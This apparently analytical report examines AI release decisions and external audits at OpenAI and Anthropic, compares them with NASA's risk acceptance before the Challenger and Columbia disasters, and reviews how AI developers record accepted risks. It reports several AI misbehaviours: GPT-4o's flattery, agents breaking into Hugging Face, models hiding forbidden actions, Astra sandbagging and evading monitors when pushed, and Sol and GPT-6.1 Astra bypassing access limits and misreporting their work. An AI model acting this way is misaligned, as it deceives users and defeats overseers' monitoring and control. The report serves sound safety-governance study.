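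Still, the new arrangement improves on the summer's. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack initially had two days at OpenAI and eventually six. They had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Four months will let people check more of that work themselves.

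A more serious gap, as thezvi points out, is that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Even if they all reported that OpenAI's tests and monitors work well, the public wouldn't know whether the chief executive had overruled the Safety Advisory Group. Transluce may come closest to checking this in 2027, because OpenAI intends to show it how test results inform release decisions.

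### Audits by law and by promise

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Everything OpenAI's assessors do depends on the company being willing. Several governments have begun to work on requirements.

Illinois has gone furthest towards compulsory audits with SB 315, which the governor had signed by August 2026. AVERI, an auditing institute led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, supports the law. AVERI distinguishes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. It argues that a credible audit needs deep and secure access to information that developers don't publish. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes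 such access as becoming a legal obligation.

Secrecy can protect the auditor too, because a developer that knows the test questions can train its model to answer them. Three Google DeepMind researchers describe a method under which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They think this will matter most when governments do the testing or when the subject is cybersecurity. An audit of this kind checks a developer's claims and can inform regulators or the public, but it doesn't authorise a release.

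California's SB 813 and AB 1405, both introduced in 2025, dealt with AI auditing. As first drafted, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state. SB 813 would have let state-designated private bodies certify developers, who would have gained some protection from lawsuits in return. Neither draft would have let an auditor block a release, and under SB 813 a developer could have gone without the certificate and the protection.

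The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is weaker in law because it is voluntary. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It has still had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the November assessments support its commitments under the accord. The auditor can advise, and can publish if the company agrees. A Standards Authority for Frontier AI is also planned but does not exist yet.

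Under Anthropic's draft federal bill, when the Commerce Department asked a court to block a model, an independent evaluator's assessment would serve as evidence for the request, and a judge would decide whether to grant it. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, explained this role for evaluators in a statement quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

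For now, outsiders with legal power mostly act after a release or after harm has occurred. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The US government used export controls against Anthropic's models in June, and the Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol.

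## Release decisions on the public record

Since April 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly explained five decisions about whether to release a model. Two models were released to the public with extra safeguards, one was released only to selected organisations, one was never released, and OpenAI withdrew the fifth within days of releasing it. The companies have disclosed much of the evidence they had, but they rarely name the person who made the decision.

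### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes that had individually looked beneficial, including a new reward signal in training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI later concluded that the changes together had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

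OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence OpenAI had before the launch. Automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some expert staff who tried the model by hand worried about its changed tone and style, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though nobody explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its launch process, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

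OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' unease, but launched it because users had liked it. In its account, OpenAI identifies the decision-maker only as "we". The testers couldn't block the launch. The tests that could block it mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used its deception tests mainly to track progress.

The A/B test was poor evidence of whether the model was good for users. Suppose a user asks whether to give up his job to sell candles. One version of the model replies that the idea is brilliant, and the other replies with a question about how he will pay the rent. If he prefers the first answer, flattery is recorded as an improvement. This is an undercutting defeater, because the users' ratings were accurate but didn't show that the model was good for them. The blogger Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to overrule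 the testers on the basis of the automated tests and the A/B test.

That is easier to say in hindsight. Testers who try every new model may often feel that something is off, and OpenAI doesn't say how often it has ignored such a feeling without harm. A company that stopped for every vague complaint would release very little. But OpenAI could have delayed the launch long enough to find out what was bothering the testers.

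OpenAI made no special announcement of the update because it expected the changes to be subtle. It later admitted that it had put too little detail in the release notes. VentureBeat (2025) reported that users soon complained that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea, including delusional and destructive ones. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday; the restoration took about 24 hours.

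OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. It blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers. In a second account on 2 May, OpenAI disclosed the testers' warning and said the launch had been "the wrong call". It promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was people's judgement and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for flattery, let volunteers try some models early, and explain the known limitations of small updates.

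### Claude Opus 4

Later that May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether the model had crossed a capability threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the model had done better than earlier ones at advising novices on biological weapons. Anthropic therefore released it under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections it had not applied to any earlier model.

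Anthropic called this decision proactive, but it probably had little choice under its own policy. The same announcement explained that the policy required stronger protections unless Anthropic had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, which it had not done for Opus 4. This rule is sensible, because otherwise a company could avoid safeguards by leaving its tests unfinished.

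The announcement doesn't name who made the decision. Anthropic's 2024 policy gave release decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

Anthropic described the protections in the announcement and in a report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Classifiers, smaller AI systems that sort text, check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers. It also uses more than 100 security controls to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so that stealing the weights would take long enough for someone to notice.

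The protections are meant to stop people from repeatedly extracting long, detailed instructions for making weapons, not from looking up a single fact such as the chemical formula for sarin. Anthropic expected people to find new ways around the protections and planned to keep improving them.

Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. In April 2026 it still found it hard to be confident whether a model had crossed a similar threshold, and it gave Claude Mythos Preview protections at least as strong. The provisional measure was therefore still in use a year later. Anthropic had treated the uncertainty as a reason to release the model with stronger safeguards, but not as a reason to withhold it.

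### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic saw early in the training of Mythos Preview that the model would probably be very capable. For the first time, it held a 24-hour review of a model's alignment before letting employees use it widely. The model passed, and employees got that access on 24 February 2026. In later tests, the model could find and exploit zero-days (security holes unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

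Anthropic decided not to make the model generally available, largely because of these abilities. Its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this decision, according to a footnote in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The assessments under that policy were favourable. Anthropic judged the risk from known chemical and biological weapons very low but not negligible, and the risk from new ones low but with substantial uncertainty. It judged the risk from misaligned behaviour very low, though higher than for earlier models. It concluded that the model could not yet speed up AI research enough to cross the policy's threshold, but it was less confident of this than for any earlier model.

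The Responsible Scaling Officer has the final say on how a new model changes Anthropic's risk analysis. But in describing the release, Anthropic again says only that "we" decided to restrict access. The same people could have decided to sell the model to everyone without breaking the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Anthropic published a full system card for the model despite not releasing it generally, which it had never done before. It disclosed that staff had discovered oversights late in the evaluation that could have led them to underestimate the model's abilities and put too much trust in monitoring its written reasoning. The model had also reached top scores on many of the clearest tests, so Anthropic had to rely more on judgement, including what employees thought of the model after using it. In rare cases Anthropic's models had done clearly forbidden things, and in even rarer cases they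 had seemed to hide them. Anthropic was not confident that it had found every problem of this kind, which makes its low estimates of risk less reassuring.

Anthropic gave Mythos to organisations that maintain important software, on the condition that they used it only for cybersecurity. They could then look for security holes and repair them before attackers had a similar tool. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi compares the decision with OpenAI's initial refusal to release GPT-2, an early language model that turned out to be harmless, but thinks Anthropic had a much more specific reason, since Mythos would have given attackers ways into essentially all the world's software. Nobody can check how much harm a general release would have done. In September, Anthropic still reserved the newer Mythos 5.1 for selected organisations, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps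 the key* (2026).

### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" cyber threshold. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, based on a few days of tests and expert opinion, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

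Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stresses that the assessment was preliminary, but OpenAI still paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first public case of a developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns, although Anthropic had already restricted access to Mythos for much the same reason.

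OpenAI spent the next few weeks gathering better evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security holes into working attacks. But the model may have partly relied on memory. In one task it failed to exploit the hole it was given, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore made a new test from 20 serious holes in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. All had become public too recently for Astra to have learned about them in training. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days. In another test, experts gave it a well-protected browser, and it built an attack that could run commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

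On 1 September, OpenAI determined that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It also announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the safeguards were good enough for release. The safeguards had to address the risks that people might use Astra for attacks and that Astra might take harmful actions nobody had asked for.

OpenAI had trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably. When testers tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past the model itself, so OpenAI also relies on classifiers and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts.

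OpenAI tested whether Astra would act on its own by giving it extremely hard hacking tasks and planting a tempting target in the surrounding test system. Attacking that target would have been cheating. Astra never tried to attack it, while Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried in 56% of tests. In simulated office work, Astra looked for a way around a warning or an access restriction in 19% of tests, compared with 64% for Sol.

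On release day, OpenAI disclosed a finding that makes these results harder to interpret. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra had more control than Sol over its written reasoning and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers pushed Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught and could sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting the monitors. A model that did this unprompted might look well aligned in tests and then evade the monitors meant to catch misbehaviour after release.

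OpenAI pointed out that most of this evidence came from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. Sol was also more likely than Astra to break restrictions without being asked. That is a reason to prefer Astra to Sol, but not to trust the monitors. On 9 September, OpenAI expanded the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to emphasise that a lack of failures in tests does not prove a model will be reliable elsewhere.

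In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI writes that "we believe" the safeguards are sufficient, but doesn't say who approved the release or what its Safety Advisory Group recommended. Its framework gives the decision to the chief executive or someone he designates.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. A limited set of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI restricted the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It warned other users that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity.

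### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and could do more complex work alone, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. But it was worse at telling users truthfully what it had done and at staying within what they had authorised. For example, it might continue a task without asking permission, or use an outside tool when doing so could be unsafe.

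These faults may be hard to separate from the improvements. OpenAI had reduced what it calls "model laziness", in which a model stops before it has finished a task. Suppose an agent is repairing a website and reaches a page it has no permission to open. A lazy agent gives up. A good one looks for another permitted way to make the repair, and asks for help if there isn't one. An overeager agent uses a password it found in somebody's files. Training that rewards an agent for finishing the job could encourage both the good behaviour and the overeager behaviour. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that this balance was difficult to find.

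Jain explained the decision publicly, but *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) attributes it only to the company. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The Journal did not identify the two evaluations on which the model had done worse, as Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* points out. Readers of these reports therefore can't tell how far the model fell short, or whether a fixed rule required OpenAI to cancel the release.

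OpenAI planned to investigate what had gone wrong and to train future models from the same base model, so not all the work would be lost. According to thezvi, Sam Altman described the cancellation on CNBC as a normal decision not to ship a model that wouldn't have been good for users. thezvi praised OpenAI for cancelling the release and being open about it. He also thought skipping a version would do the company little harm, since GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old. The decision was separate from the training pause OpenAI had announced a few days earlier.

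### Which warnings counted

| Model | What raised the alarm | Could it block a release? | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Expert testers' unease | No | Released it, then withdrew it |
| Claude Opus 4 | Possible help with weapons | Yes, unless the company added safeguards | Released it with those safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Ability to find and exploit zero-days | Not under the Responsible Scaling Policy | Gave it to selected organisations |
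| GPT-6 Astra | Possible, then confirmed, Critical cyber ability | Yes, until safeguards were sufficient | Released it and restricted its strongest cyber abilities |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse results on deception and staying within scope | Unclear | Cancelled the release |

A warning could change a release decision without formal power to block it. Anthropic restricted Mythos although its policy would have allowed a general release. But such a warning works only if managers choose to act on it, and for GPT-4o they chose not to. The rules for Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra left managers less choice, though they only required the companies to add safeguards, and both models were released.

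OpenAI faced a similar choice with GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra. Each new version was better in some ways but gave staff reason to worry about its behaviour. OpenAI released the first and cancelled the second, which is consistent with it keeping its May 2025 promise to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch. But there are other possible explanations. GPT-4o's testers had only a vague feeling of concern, while GPT-6.1 Astra's testers could show that it did worse than its predecessor. The later decision also came two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, when regulators and the press were watching the company closely.

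The companies were also stricter about uncertainty over a model's abilities than about uncertainty over their safeguards. When Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't rule out a dangerous ability, they acted as if the model might have it. This fits the principle behind safety cases that a system should be assumed unsafe until someone shows otherwise. But OpenAI released Astra while it was still investigating how well the model could evade monitors, and Anthropic released Opus 4 expecting people to find new ways past its protections.

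This difference has a practical reason. A company can respond to doubt about an ability by adding a safeguard, but if it doubts the safeguard too, it may have to delay the release. A company that waited for certainty would never release anything, because no safeguard is perfect.

### The decisions nobody hears about

These five cases can't show how often developers listen to warnings. Companies have much more reason to publicise a decision to hold back a dangerous model than a decision to release one over objections. Only OpenAI's second account of the GPT-4o update records an objection that the company overruled, and OpenAI published that account after users had noticed the problem. If the update had caused no trouble, the testers' unease would probably have remained private.

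Suppose a company's testers object to ten planned releases. The company cancels two and announces both decisions. It goes ahead with the other eight, one of which goes visibly wrong, and a public explanation reveals that testers had objected. Outsiders now know of three objections and see that the company listened to two, when it actually listened to two out of ten. The seven releases with undisclosed objections may have been harmless, or the company may have been lucky.

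The public record can also make developers look less careful than they are. A company may delay a model, fix it and release it without mentioning the delay. If Altman was right that cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was a normal decision, there may have been others like it.

The four more cautious decisions also don't show that developers have become more careful since April 2025, because all five cases come from two companies, which wrote or supplied most of the evidence about them.

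## How NASA recorded the risks it accepted

The public knows far more about the risks NASA accepted on the Space Shuttle than about those AI developers have accepted, largely because two fatal accidents led to public inquiries. *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and *Columbia* broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003. All seven people aboard each shuttle died. In both cases, the fault that destroyed the shuttle had appeared on earlier flights, and NASA staff had recorded it, discussed it in reviews and approved the next launch.

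### Lists, waivers and reviews

NASA required most shuttle systems to be fail-safe, meaning that the crew could still end the mission safely after one failure. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) explains that engineers sorted components by the worst result of a failure. If a Criticality 1 component failed, NASA could lose the shuttle or its crew. A Criticality 1R component posed the same danger but had a backup (R for redundant). NASA put each Criticality 1 component on a critical items list, with a "rationale for retention", the reason for keeping it. Each one also needed a waiver, which was formal permission to fly it even though it wasn't fail-safe.

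At the time, the flight readiness review had four levels. Contractors certified in writing that their hardware was ready. Project managers at NASA's centres then reviewed its readiness, followed by the programme manager in Houston and, about two weeks before launch, headquarters. A final meeting the day before launch dealt with unfinished work and new problems. The process depended on managers and contractors at each level telling those at the next about anything serious.

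### The booster seals

The shuttle's two solid rocket boosters came in steel segments made by Morton Thiokol. At each field joint, where workers connected two segments at the launch site, a rubber O-ring had to hold in the burning gas, with a second O-ring as backup.

In a 1977 test, the metal parts of the joint bent apart under pressure instead of closing. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol didn't think the bending would cause significant problems. In 1980 NASA classified the joint as 1R, although it admitted in the same entry that the second ring might not seal once pressure passed 40% of the maximum.

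Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, the gas burned 0.053 inches into one of them. Nobody reported this at the headquarters readiness review for the next flight.

Marshall's managers concluded from more tests that they couldn't count on the backup, and in December 1982 they changed the joint to Criticality 1. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed the waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the sixth flight. Two NASA officials later said that the agency had approved the waiver so that the flight could go ahead, but Weeks denied this.

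The new classification changed few minds. Glynn Lunney, who had handled the waiver as programme manager, told the Rogers Commission that he had expected both seals to work except when the parts fit badly, an exception that did not appear in the critical items list. Staff also kept writing "1R" on problem reports, and one tracking system still had the old label five weeks after the accident.

After the tenth flight, in February 1984, engineers found two more eroded rings. Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring, and a ring missing 0.095 inches had sealed in the laboratory, which left a margin of about 5%. Managers therefore approved the next flight while "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". Later tests raised the laboratory figure to 0.125 inches.

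A safety check was probably making the damage more common. Before launch, technicians pumped air between the rings to look for leaks. At low pressure, the putty that shielded the rings could hide a bad seal, so NASA raised the pressure. But the higher pressure could punch holes in the putty, which let jets of hot gas through after ignition. Only one of the first nine flights had damage in a field joint, compared with more than half of the flights after the change.

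In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest launch until then. Soot got past the first ring in two field joints, and a second ring showed heat effects for the first time. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made this more likely, but called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable". An 18-page analysis went to one review, but the account that later reached headquarters was one page long and did not mention temperature.

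The damage on that April's flight was a stronger warning. The first ring in a nozzle joint, at the base of the booster, never sealed. It eroded by 0.171 inches, more than twice the maximum of 0.070 inches that Thiokol's latest model predicted, and the backup ring eroded by eight times its predicted maximum. The Rogers Commission calculated that a similar error in the prediction for a field joint would mean 0.225 inches of erosion, well beyond what the laboratory tests had covered.

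Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone resolved the problem or justified going ahead. He then waived it for six flights in a row. He told the Rogers Commission that the constraint obliged his team to check before each flight that the latest damage was still within the range they had seen before. The constraint covered only the nozzle joint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, pointed out that if the analysis of that joint was wrong, the analysis of the field joint was suspect too.

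Marshall didn't tell the programme manager or headquarters about the constraint, although NASA's rules required it to. It did tell headquarters about the nozzle damage, and presented a higher test pressure as the fix. All four nozzle joints already tested at that pressure had eroded.

In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for a long time. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, wrote the request to close the O-ring problem while his colleagues were still looking for a repair. When asked why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he rejected the request, but on 23 January 1986 staff mistakenly marked the problem closed. As a result, Challenger's reviews included neither the launch constraint for the O-rings nor a seventh waiver of it.

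### The night before Challenger

On 27 January, forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site to fall to the low twenties Fahrenheit. Thiokol's engineers told Marshall by teleconference that NASA should not launch with the O-rings below 53°F. According to the Rogers Commission, Mulloy disagreed and returned to the rationale from the 1982 critical items list, that the first ring would be enough. That rationale did not account for the effect of cold on the rubber. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it.

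Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Jerry Mason, a senior executive, then told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and Thiokol recommended launching.

Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to show Marshall that a motor was ready, but that evening his team had tried to prove that it would fail, and couldn't. A safety case puts the burden of proof on showing that a system is safe.

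The engineers had better evidence than they realised. People on the call looked only at the temperatures of flights with damaged O-rings, which showed no clear pattern. The Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four of the coldest flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. Challenger launched with its joints at about 31°F.

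Nobody had invited safety staff to the teleconference. Stanley Reinartz, who managed Marshall's shuttle projects, decided not to tell the programme manager about it, so the officials who gave final approval never heard the engineers' objection.

NASA had gone from five flights in 1984 to nine in 1985, and the Commission described "unrelenting pressure" from the accelerating schedule. The effect of this pressure on the teleconference is less clear. Boisjoly felt that his managers were under great pressure to launch, while Mason said that Marshall's remarks had made little difference to his thinking.

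### Did managers knowingly gamble?

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, called the decisions "a kind of Russian roulette". When a shuttle flew with eroded seals and nothing happened, managers lowered their standards for the next flight. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the Commission believed that Thiokol's and Marshall's managers either knew how dangerous the joints were or ought to have known.

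In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that managers had mostly followed NASA's rules and believed the shuttle was safe enough, rather than knowingly gambling with lives to keep to a schedule. She used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the process by which people come to accept a known departure from a requirement because nothing has yet gone wrong. NASA first accepted some O-ring erosion, then erosion up to a calculated limit, and then a flight that exceeded the limit. Each decision seemed reasonable compared with the previous one. In her account, schedules and budgets influenced these decisions by shaping what people considered normal.

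The testimony fits Vaughan's account fairly well. Lunney and Mulloy seem to have believed in the backup ring, and if so, they were not knowingly gambling on a single seal. But under their own critical items list, they were not supposed to rely on it, so their sincerity only partly excuses them. If Vaughan is right, replacing reckless managers would not have been enough, because conscientious ones could have made the same decisions.

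Feynman also found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at around 1 in 100, while managers put it at around 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expect to lose one.

NASA flew 24 shuttle missions without a loss before the Challenger accident, too few to show whether the managers or the engineers were right about the risk. If the risk per flight was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the chance of 24 safe flights was 0.99^24, or about 79%. If it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, the chance was almost 100%. The safe flights were only about 1.3 times as likely on the managers' estimate as on the engineers'. After 113 missions, NASA had lost two shuttles, or about one every 57 missions.

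### Foam on Columbia

Insulating foam covered the shuttle's large external tank. NASA's original specification allowed no debris from the critical parts of the tank, because the orbiter, the part that carried the crew, had a fragile heat shield. On the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged the shield so much that NASA had to replace more than 300 of its tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with pictures.

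The largest pieces of foam came from the bipod ramp, a wedge near the struts that joined the tank to the orbiter. When part of the ramp came off in 1983, NASA recorded an In-Flight Anomaly, a problem that staff had to resolve, or prove harmless, before the next launch. Staff closed the anomaly after repairing the orbiter's tiles, without correcting the cause. In 1988 debris from a booster knocked a tile off *Atlantis*. A thick aluminium plate happened to lie underneath, and the mission's commander thought the heat might otherwise have burned through.

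By the early 1990s, NASA was treating foam loss mainly as a "turnaround" issue, meaning that it affected how much repair the orbiter needed between flights. After another large piece came off in 1992, one NASA office called the damage an "accepted flight risk", a known threat that NASA chose to tolerate. Another office said that foam loss was not a "safety-of-flight issue", which meant that it posed no threat to the crew or vehicle. NASA's definition of an accepted risk required its cause to be unlikely to recur, and foam loss did not meet that requirement.

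On 7 October 2002, during mission STS-112, a piece about a foot long broke off the ramp and struck a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended recording an In-Flight Anomaly, as the agency had done for every earlier ramp loss it had noticed. The programme's managers instead assigned the tank project an "action" to find the cause and suggest a remedy, which did not have to be finished before the next launch. The action was due on 5 December, and the next mission, STS-113, was due to launch on 10 November. The deadline later slipped until after Columbia's mission.

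At the readiness review for STS-113, the tank project argued that the shuttle was safe to fly. It said that the ramp's design had not changed, which was wrong, that experienced people had applied the foam, and that foam had not yet caused dangerous damage. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that no foam would come off the ramp, partly by leaving out earlier losses. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board put the actual rate of loss at about 10% of flights. At that rate, the chance of losing ramp foam on at least one of the next two flights was 19%. Managers agreed to call the foam an accepted risk and signed the certificate.

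Columbia was the second of those flights. Its readiness documents did not mention the unresolved foam loss, because an "action" did not have to appear there. On 16 January 2003, 81.7 seconds after launch, a piece between 21 and 27 inches long broke off the ramp and hit the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour, according to a case study by NASA (2011). Managers declined to request pictures of the wing while Columbia was in orbit. Linda Ham, who chaired the team running the mission, had attended the STS-113 review. Five days after the strike, she emailed a colleague that the rationale for flying "was lousy then and still is".

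### A date on a screen saver

NASA had promised to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, by 19 February 2004. The station was late and over budget, and missing the date risked losing support from the White House and Congress. Meeting the date meant preparing and launching ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to it. By December 2002 the programmes thought that a launch between 19 March and 19 April was most likely, but the target stayed the same.

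Senior managers told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that there had been no undue schedule pressure. Many staff disagreed, and the Board thought the weight of evidence supported them. Columbia's mission was unrelated to the station, but NASA planned to modify the orbiter for station flights straight afterwards. STS-113 also had to bring home a station crew who were approaching their 180-day limit in space. The Board concluded that the schedule appeared to have influenced the decision to record the STS-112 foam loss as an action. It did not claim that anyone had knowingly put the schedule ahead of the crew's safety.

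The Board adopted Vaughan's term for NASA's gradual acceptance of foam loss. Much of the pattern was the same as before Challenger, even though NASA had studied that accident closely.

### Orion's heat shield

NASA faced a similar decision after Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon in 2022. The heat shield on its Orion capsule should have worn away evenly during the return through the atmosphere, but charred material broke off in more than 100 places. In December 2024 NASA announced that gas had built up inside the material and cracked it, and that an independent review team agreed. NASA kept the shield already fitted to the Artemis II capsule, but changed the route through the atmosphere so that the capsule would spend less time in the conditions that had caused the cracking.

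Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield specialist who flew on the first shuttle mission after Columbia, objected publicly, arguing that NASA didn't understand the cracking well enough to predict how the shield would behave. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, reviewed the decision in January 2026 and let it stand.

This was a better argument than the one for STS-113, because NASA had identified a cause and changed the flight to deal with it. Artemis II carried four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026 and brought them home safely. One safe landing doesn't settle the dispute with Camarda, since a heat shield with a 1 in 20 chance of failing would also protect its crew 95% of the time.

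### What the record needed

An accepted risk needs an owner who has the authority to stop the activity and must report the risk to their superiors. For foam, two offices gave conflicting answers and nobody had to reconcile them. Mulloy owned the O-ring constraint, but he could waive it without his superiors knowing it existed.

The owner needs evidence, including evidence against going ahead. *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (Columbia Accident Investigation Board, 2003) found that shuttle safety staff frequently accepted critical risks without supporting analysis. A good entry would give the prediction, the result and the size of any error, such as a result of 0.171 inches against a predicted maximum of 0.070 inches.

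The acceptance also needs an expiry date before the next dangerous step. NASA set a deadline for explaining the STS-112 foam loss, but missing it did not stop a launch. An expiry date can also become a formality, as the six O-ring waivers show, so each renewal should require new evidence and a second person's agreement.

The record of an accepted risk should also state in advance what would reopen the decision. NASA re-examined a hazard when engineers changed the design, but the Board found no process for updating the analysis when something went wrong in flight. For the O-rings, an entry in early 1985 might have read: "Accepted by the programme manager for the next two flights. Reopen if erosion exceeds 0.090 inches, if a second ring erodes, or if the forecast is below 53°F." The damage found that June would have met the first two conditions. If NASA had still been flying the same joints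 the following January, the forecast would have met the third, and the decision would have been reopened without anyone at Thiokol having to prove that the seals would fail.

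## How AI developers record accepted risks

A NASA manager waived the same launch constraint six times in a row without his superiors knowing that the constraint existed. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework calls for a fuller record, including the foreseeable conditions under which OpenAI's reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold. In the hacking challenge example, one such condition would be users building tools that let the model match the apprentices' score.

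### When OpenAI has to look again

OpenAI promises to update a Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its basis for accepting the risk. It gives three examples: further training changes what the model can do, OpenAI connects the model to its own systems in a riskier way, or a serious incident occurs. OpenAI then carries out a new risk assessment and updates the report "as appropriate". The promise covers only models subject to the EU's AI Act.

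Even if nothing has gone wrong, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary in three situations:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one that OpenAI has already assessed, a test that comes from the EU's Code of Practice.

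The exception for a planned release can apply even if the release is later cancelled. In September 2026, OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra the following month, but then cancelled it. If a decision on an older model's report had been due that September, OpenAI could have skipped the update because of the planned launch. The framework has no rule for cancelled releases.

The six-month deadline may rarely matter. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. A model replaced after two months may no longer be among the company's most capable when its first routine review would be due, although customers may keep using it for much longer. The company would then reassess the model's risk only if somebody noticed that the original reasons for accepting it no longer held.

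OpenAI also promises to keep a changelog for the framework, a dated list of what it changed and why, and to publish the reasons for any material change within 30 days. It does not promise a changelog for Model Reports, where one would show how its view of a particular model had developed.

### The stricter European wording

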